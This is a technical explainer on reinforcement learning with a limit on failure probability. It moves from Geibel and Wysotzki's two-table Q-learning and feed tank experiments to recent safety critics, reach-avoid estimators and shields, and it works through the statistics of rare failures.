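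Geibel and Wysotzki avoid random policies partly because they want the agent's behaviour to be predictable. A policy with memory can sometimes provide that predictability with little loss of success. In the three-state example, the agent can follow the same rule in every run by acting for 21 steps and then stopping. This gives a failure probability of 0.089 and lowers the probability of success by only about one percentage point. In the chain, memory can't replace randomisation within a run, because the agent passes through s0 only once. The operator could alternate between careful and quick runs on a predictable schedule, but every second passenger would still face a 10% risk.

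The agent also has to abide by the result of a lottery. In the three-state example, an agent that draws "wait" has a reason to draw again, since waiting achieves nothing. If it draws once more, it acts in 99% of runs and fails in 9.9%, which exceeds the limit. The bookkeeping rule prevents this by treating the draw as a random outcome. The budget of 0.09 becomes 0.1 if the agent draws "act" and 0 if it draws "wait", and a budget of 0 rules out a second draw.

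## How can an agent learn both numbers from experience?

The methods so far need the transition probabilities. An agent without them can still estimate the expected return and failure probability of its actions by trying the actions in a simulator or in the real process. Geibel and Wysotzki do this with a variant of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with one estimate for each action in each state. The agent corrects an entry every time it takes that action in that state.

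### Two tables and one next action

Their agent keeps two tables. Q(s, a) estimates the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards, and F(s, a) estimates the probability of failure. When the agent takes a in s, receives a reward r and a failure cost c, and arrives in s′, it makes two updates:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a\*)]

F(s, a) ← (1 − α) F(s, a) + α [c + F(s′, a\*)]

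The cost c is the failure signal defined earlier, which is 1 when the agent leaves a failure state for the extra state η and 0 otherwise. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a new observation moves the old estimate. The next action a\* has the highest score ξQ − F in s′, where ξ is the weight on return. If two actions tie, the agent takes the one with the higher Q.

Both updates must use the same a\*, because otherwise the two tables would describe different policies. Suppose that in state s1 of the two-step chain, the update for Q used the action with the highest return, which is the quick one, worth 8.5, and the update for F used the action with the lowest failure probability, which is the careful one that never fails. The quick action in s0 would then appear to have a return of 6.65 and a failure probability of 0.1, a combination that no policy achieves.

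An agent with a single table of scores would choose the same actions, but it could not separate a score into its two parts. With two tables, it can compare F directly with the failure budget ω.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on the agent's experience. If α is 1/n on the nth try of an action, each new observation counts as much as each earlier one. F for the quick action in s1 is then the fraction of tries that failed, provided that the entry for the failure state is already 1. The true value is 0.05, but after 20 tries there is a 36% chance that the agent has seen no failures, so F is still 0. The estimates for s0 lag further behind because a failure in s1 cannot affect them until a later run passes from s0 to s1.

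### Raising the weight on return

The agent does not know in advance which ξ suits its limit ω on the probability of failure, so it tries increasing values, starting with ξ = 0. At ξ = 0 only failure matters, and the agent learns the safest policy. If this policy's failure probability exceeds ω, no policy can meet the limit. Otherwise the agent raises ξ a little and learns again, starting from the tables it already has. It stops when the failure probability in some state of interest rises above ω, and returns to the last policy that met the limit.

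A weight of ξ has the same effect as a failure penalty of 1/ξ, so in the chain the search passes through three policies:

| Weight ξ | Policy learned | Expected return | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.083 | careful-careful | 5 | 0 |
| 0.083 to 0.1 | quick-careful | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| above 0.1 | quick-quick | 6.65 | 0.145 |

With ω = 0.05, the search stops as soon as it reaches quick-careful and outputs careful-careful, which has a return of 5. It misses careful-quick, which has a return of 5.5 and fails in exactly 5% of runs, because no weight selects that policy. It also misses the option of tossing a coin to choose between careful-careful and quick-careful, which has a return of 5.6. The loss in return grows as ω approaches 0.1. With ω = 0.099, the search still outputs careful-careful, although choosing randomly between the same two policies with suitable odds could achieve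 a return of about 6.19.

These losses occur even if both tables are perfectly accurate. Large steps in ξ can cause further losses. If the agent raises ξ by 0.06 at a time, it goes from careful-careful at 0.06 to quick-quick at 0.12 and never tries quick-careful, which would be the best deterministic policy for ω = 0.12.

The coin toss would be easy to add, since the search has already found both policies, but Geibel and Wysotzki exclude random policies. They suggest that using a different weight in each state might lead to better policies. In the chain, a weight of 0.05 in s0 and 0.11 in s1 produces careful-quick, but the agent would have to search for a separate weight for every state.

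### When the estimates settle

For a fixed ξ, Geibel and Wysotzki can guarantee convergence in a finite MDP if the return and the failure probability have the same discount factor. The score is then an ordinary expected return with a reward of ξr − c at each step, so the usual theory of Q-learning applies.

F equals the probability of failure only without discounting, so the return must be undiscounted too. The guarantee then also requires that every policy reaches an absorbing state with probability 1, as in the chain, or that the shortest-path assumption holds with failure states counted as terminal.

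Unequal discount factors can make the agent switch back and forth between policies. Suppose a machine earns 1 for every step it runs and fails with probability 0.01 on each step. The agent can stop the machine safely, but then receives no further reward. The return has discount factor γ = 0.9, the failure probability is undiscounted, and ξ = 0.05.

If the current policy is to stop, running for one step before stopping scores 0.05 × 1 − 0.01 = 0.04. Stopping at once scores 0, so the agent switches to running. If the current policy is to keep running, the expected return is about 9.2, but the machine is certain to fail eventually. Running then scores 0.05 × 9.2 − 1 = −0.54, so the agent switches to stopping. The best policy, which cannot be both stationary and deterministic, runs the machine for 16 steps and then stops, because by then the discounted reward for another step no longer makes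 up for the risk.

Discounting the failure probability by the same factor stops the switching, but in this example the agent settles on running the machine until it fails, because each step adds 0.05 to the weighted return and only 0.009 to the discounted failure probability. Geibel and Wysotzki suggest learning with the discounted probability while keeping an undiscounted estimate to check against the budget. This policy would not pass that check, since its true failure probability is 1.

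They conjecture that learning still converges with unequal discount factors, though possibly to a worse policy, when a run can never return to an earlier state. In preliminary experiments, their agent sometimes oscillated between policies, but those policies were sensible.

### The grid world

Geibel and Wysotzki first tested the search on the six-by-six grid world with a failure budget of 0.13 in every state. Error states fill two sides of the grid. One goal lies next to them and the other is in the opposite corner. Each move goes in the wrong direction with probability 0.21, and reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, discounted by γ = 0.9 per step.

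Under the safest policy, the agent sometimes heads for the more distant goal to stay away from the error states. The search stopped at ξ = 0.64, equivalent to a penalty of about 1.56 goal rewards, and produced the policy already described. That policy lies between the safest one (average return 0.442) and the one with the highest return (0.46).

The discount factors were unequal here, so the agent could have oscillated. It settled because the learning rate shrank towards 0, which stops the estimates from changing whether or not the policy is the best. Learning with the discounted failure probability produced the same policy. The test shows the search can work without the guarantee, but there was little to gain, since the highest average return was only 4% above the safest policy's.

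### The feed tank

The larger test uses a tank that feeds a distillation column, which separates two substances. The column works best when the outflow from the tank is 0.8, but the inflow is random, and a run fails if the tank level leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75. The agent chooses one of 21 outflow settings at each of 16 steps. Its penalty is the squared difference between the outflow and 0.8, summed over the steps.

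Geibel and Wysotzki trained a closed-loop controller, which observes the tank level before each choice, and an open-loop controller, which follows a schedule fixed in advance. They compared both with an earlier analytical method by Li, Wendt and colleagues, which also produces a fixed schedule. The table gives the squared deviation when the level must stay in range in at least 80% or 90% of runs.

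| Controller | 80% required safety | 90% required safety |
|---|---|---|
| analytical, open loop | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| learned, closed loop | 0.00758 | 0.02 |
| learned, open loop | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The learned figures are averages over ten training runs, with 1,000 test runs of each resulting policy. The closed-loop controller had the lowest deviation at both levels, but it had information that the analytical schedule does not use. Only the two open-loop rows allow a comparison of learning with analysis alone, and there learning did better at 80% and worse at 90%.

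Geibel and Wysotzki point to the number of states to explain the worse result at 90%. An open-loop agent needs to remember its past actions to estimate the failure probability. If it has kept the outflow low for several steps, for example, the tank is probably fuller than usual. Before the last step there are 21¹⁵ possible sequences of past actions, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, so the agent has to use neural networks instead of tables. Training was harder, and the failure probability rose much faster with ξ than for the closed-loop controller. The inability to react to the tank level cannot explain the worse result, because the analytical schedule cannot react either.

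The analytical method has the advantage when the system is linear and the inflows are normally distributed, but learning requires neither assumption. Geibel and Wysotzki also applied learning to a harder version of the problem, in which the concentrations of the two substances had to stay within limits. The lowest failure probability they reached was 0.062, so the agent could not have met a limit of 0.05. They expect more information about the inflows would lower this probability.

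In the simpler version, adding the tank levels from the previous two steps improved the score for many values of ξ. Inflows at neighbouring steps are strongly correlated, so the current level alone leaves out information relevant to the future. The estimates fluctuated as ξ rose, and Geibel and Wysotzki got better results by choosing the policy with the highest return among all those within the budget than by choosing the one with the largest ξ.

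#### A learner that looks only at returns

They also tried Neuneier and Mihatsch's learning method, which has a setting for how strongly it seeks or avoids variation in the return. The method learned to choose an outflow of 0.8 at every step, regardless of the setting.

That policy has a squared deviation of 0 in every run, which is the best possible return. Because its return never varies, even the most cautious setting gives no reason to change it. But with average inflows, the policy raises the tank level from 0.4 to 0.74 in the first four steps, and slightly more inflow than average takes the level past 0.75. Failure does not affect the return here, so a method that uses only the return cannot detect failure.

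### How many runs without a failure?

A budget of 10% or 20% is easy to check because, at a failure probability of 0.1, 1,000 test runs give an estimate to within about two percentage points. Many real budgets are far smaller, and then most tests contain no failures.

If a policy fails with probability p, it gets through n independent runs without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that the clean runs leave plausible at 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the result is

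p ≈ 3/n.

A thousand runs without a failure support an upper limit of 0.3% on the probability of failure. Showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs if none fail, or about 47,000 if one does.

A policy also has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. If it fails once in 20,000 runs, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. If it fails once in a million runs, the chance is 97%.

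A test without failures is weaker evidence that a policy is safe when many policies are tested. Suppose the ξ search produces 20 policies that all fail at exactly 1 in 10,000, and the operator tests each in 30,000 independent runs. Each policy has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so there is a 64% chance that at least one will show none. The operator therefore needs new test runs for whichever policy the search selects.

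Rare failures also distort the tables during learning. With a constant learning rate of 0.01 and a true failure probability of 0.0001, one failure adds about 0.01 to F, which is 100 times the correct value. After about 460 tries without another failure, the estimate falls below the correct value, and the next failure is, on average, still thousands of tries away. F is therefore too low about 95% of the time. A smaller learning rate reduces these swings, but the agent needs many more tries to learn F.

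Simulation makes 30,000 runs practical, but they establish the simulator's failure rate, and the real process may fail in ways the modeller left out.

### Replacing the table with a neural network

A table needs an entry for every state, which is impossible when the state includes the exact position and speed of each joint of a robot. In recent work, researchers therefore train neural networks to estimate failure probability, or a related measure of safety, from the state. They often call such an estimator a safety critic. If it also accounts for reaching a goal, they call it a reach-avoid value function.

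*Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a fixed policy reaches the goal before failing. It trains a network on pairs of successive states. The training target is 1 in the goal, 0 in failure, and the network's own estimate for the next state everywhere else. This is the F update with success in place of failure. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) shows that the probability of reaching a target within a time limit without entering an avoid set also equals an ordinary reinforcement learning value.

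The method requires every run to end in the goal or in failure eventually, since otherwise the equation again has several solutions.

#### Why training needs both outcomes

Fontanari and colleagues trained another network for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with no goal and only falls as labelled outcomes. The network classified every state as unsafe, including the 23.6% of tested states that were in fact safe. The only fixed target was 0, so nothing in training pushed the estimates up.

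Over an infinite horizon, an estimate of 0 may even be correct. A robot pushed at random forever may be certain to fall eventually, although it rarely falls within the 500 steps of the test. Geibel and Wysotzki's table avoids this problem in tasks with a goal, because reaching the goal ends the run with a failure cost of 0.

Training only on successes is the opposite mistake, because an estimate of 1 everywhere fits the data perfectly. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, note that researchers usually discard the failed attempts when people operate robots to collect training data. Their own method keeps these attempts and uses them to train a planner that estimates each plan's probability of reaching the goal before failing, and they report higher success rates on manipulation tasks. The estimates depend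 on how people collected the data, since a dataset with extra failures makes the same plan look more dangerous.

#### Checking the estimates

A probability estimate is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of runs succeed from the states where the estimate is 0.9. Fontanari and colleagues tested only whether their network correctly identifies states with a success probability of at least 0.99. They chose 1,000 states in Hopper and 1,000 in a simulated race between two drones, and ran the policy 4,000 times from each state. For more than 95% of the states, these runs were enough to determine whether the true probability was at least 0.99.

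The network was compared with a method that assumes the worst possible disturbances. In the drone race, the network missed fewer dangerous states at the standard thresholds and raised somewhat fewer false alarms. The worst-case method could miss fewer only with a stricter threshold, which raised its false alarm rate above 6%. For Hopper, the worst-case method's median rate of missed failures was about 4 percentage points higher than the network's, and the network raised almost no false alarms.

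The comparison used random disturbances, which favours the probabilistic method because it assumes them. That method also took about 8.5 hours in total for Hopper, compared with 6 minutes. The researchers chose a level of 0.99 partly because stricter levels would have needed many more runs, so their results do not show whether the network can recognise a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, or whether an estimate of 0.7 means 70%.

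#### Correcting for the discount factor

In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) discount their estimator to make it converge and prove that the result is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely. But the bound can be very loose on long tasks. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always reaches the goal after 200 steps receives an estimate of only 0.13.

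An agent can correct this by estimating the average of γᵀ over successful runs, where T is the number of steps to the goal, and dividing the bound by that average. In the example, the bound and the average are both 0.13, so the corrected estimate is 1. The corrected estimate is no longer guaranteed to stay at or below the true probability, because dividing by a number below 1 can raise it too far if either the bound or the average is wrong.

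Another source of error in their estimator is that it gives failure the opposite value to success, instead of 0, so in the chain it counts each failure twice. Correcting for the number of steps does not fix this, since the correction takes only successful runs into account. For quick-quick with γ = 0.99, the corrected estimate is 0.71, although the policy reaches the goal with probability 0.855.

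The estimator can lead to a good policy without being well calibrated. Its signal can vary with the state, while a plain discounted probability gives the agent no positive signal until it reaches the goal. With the same amount of training and the same correction for time, the simulated Hopper reached its goal in 94% of runs with this estimator and 32% with the plain discounted probability.

#### Learning how fast safety decays

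When a task has no natural end, the failure probability may be 1 from every state and so distinguish none of them. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, learn how quickly the probability of remaining safe declines instead. After many steps, under suitable conditions, it is approximately

P(no failure in t steps from s) ≈ k × φ(s) × gᵗ

where k is a constant, g measures the safety of the policy as a whole, and φ(s) measures how safe state s is compared with other states. For the machine that fails with probability 0.01 per step, g is 0.99. A machine that fails with probability 0.001 has a g of 0.999. Both fail eventually, but after 100 steps the first has survived in about 37% of runs and the second in about 90%.

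The method learns g and a version of φ for each state and action, but the scale of this version is arbitrary. It can rank actions by safety but doesn't give the probability of failure, so an operator cannot compare it directly with ω.

Jang and colleagues tested the ranking on a real robot arm that had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan. They trained it on 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failures. At each step, the program drew 50 possible actions from a policy that imitated the demonstrations and took the one with the tenth-highest safety score. This worked better than a policy trained only on the successes.

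Taking the action with the highest score did not work as well. The researchers attribute this to unusual actions for which the network had too little data to give a reliable score. Choosing the maximum also favours actions whose safety the network happens to overestimate. Each setting had only 20 trials, and a failure rate of up to 14% would be plausible even after 20 trials without a failure.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) limits the horizon differently, by predicting only whether a simulated four-legged robot will avoid a terminating failure over the next several steps. The method combines several estimators, gives extra weight to the pessimistic ones, and adjusts the robot's action when the predicted safety is low. The paper reports fewer catastrophic failures under noise, pushes and changes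 of terrain. A short horizon gives the network frequent feedback, but the estimators cannot detect a dead end that leads to failure only after those steps.

### Do the limits hold?

A budget for the finished policy does not limit failures during learning. The agent in the chain has to try the quick actions to find out how dangerous they are, and each try may end in failure. Jang and colleagues warn that their estimator can overestimate safety early in learning, when the policy and the estimates are still changing.

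Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, try to reduce failures during learning with a shield, a program that changes the agent's choices when they look unsafe. Their agent steers through a simulated city by choosing manoeuvres, such as driving to the next intersection on the left. A set of logical rules gives the probability that each single step is safe. The estimator learns the probability that the whole manoeuvre is safe, using the target

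p × [b + (1 − b) × S(s′)]

where p is the safety of the current step, b is the probability that the manoeuvre ends in s′, and S(s′) is the estimated safety of the rest of it. Every manoeuvre has a maximum length, so this equation has only one solution.

The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each manoeuvre by the manoeuvre's estimated safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the agent has a 0.8 probability of choosing a manoeuvre that is safe half the time and a 0.2 probability of choosing one that is always safe. The shield changes these probabilities to 2/3 and 1/3, which lowers the chance of a violation from 40% to 33%. It does not guarantee that the risk stays below a set limit.

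In the experiments, this method greatly reduced violations during training. When the estimator learned alongside the policy on the larger map, the method had 87% fewer violations than unshielded manoeuvres and 83% fewer than an approach that adjusts a penalty for violations. Those were the only two baselines that consistently completed the task. Some other baselines had few violations because they never learned to reach the goal.

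Violations were close to zero when the estimator was trained beforehand, but that training requires data. On a smaller map, where the car sometimes repeated its previous move instead of making the one the agent chose, the pretrained version had 98% fewer violations than a shield that looked only one step ahead. The researchers assumed correct safety rules and perfect sensors. They judged the estimator's accuracy from maps of its output. These maps marked the right areas as dangerous, but they do not show whether the probabilities were accurate.

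Pan and colleagues do not enforce their limit at every stage of training. They set the required probability of reaching the goal to 0.5, and the trained policies generally exceeded it by a wide margin. For Hopper, settings from 0.1 to 0.7 all gave high success rates, while settings of 0.8 and above raised the cost sharply and improved success only slightly. The setting therefore affected learning but did not determine the final success rate as an exact constraint would.

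Fontanari and colleagues used their estimator as a shield after training. A fast policy controlled Hopper until the predicted success probability at the next state fell below 0.99, at which point a more cautious backup policy took over. They ran 100 trials for each of 11 random seeds, with and without the shield:

| Largest disturbance (m/s) | Success with shield | Success without shield |
|---|---|---|
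| 0.10 | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| 0.15 (as in training) | 97.2% | 90.8% |
| 0.20 | 91.0% | 83.1% |

The shield helped at every disturbance level, but at the level used in training the robot still failed in 2.8% of runs, nearly three times the 1% expected from the threshold. Fontanari and colleagues believe this is because the fast policy visited states unlike those in the training data.

The switching rule could also cause failures, even with a perfect estimator. Suppose each step carries a 1% chance of an unavoidable fall, and the backup policy is otherwise certain to succeed. The average success probability at the next state is always 0.99, so the shield never takes over, yet the robot falls in 63% of 100-step runs. The rule allows a new 1% risk at every step, like an agent that replans with its full budget each time.
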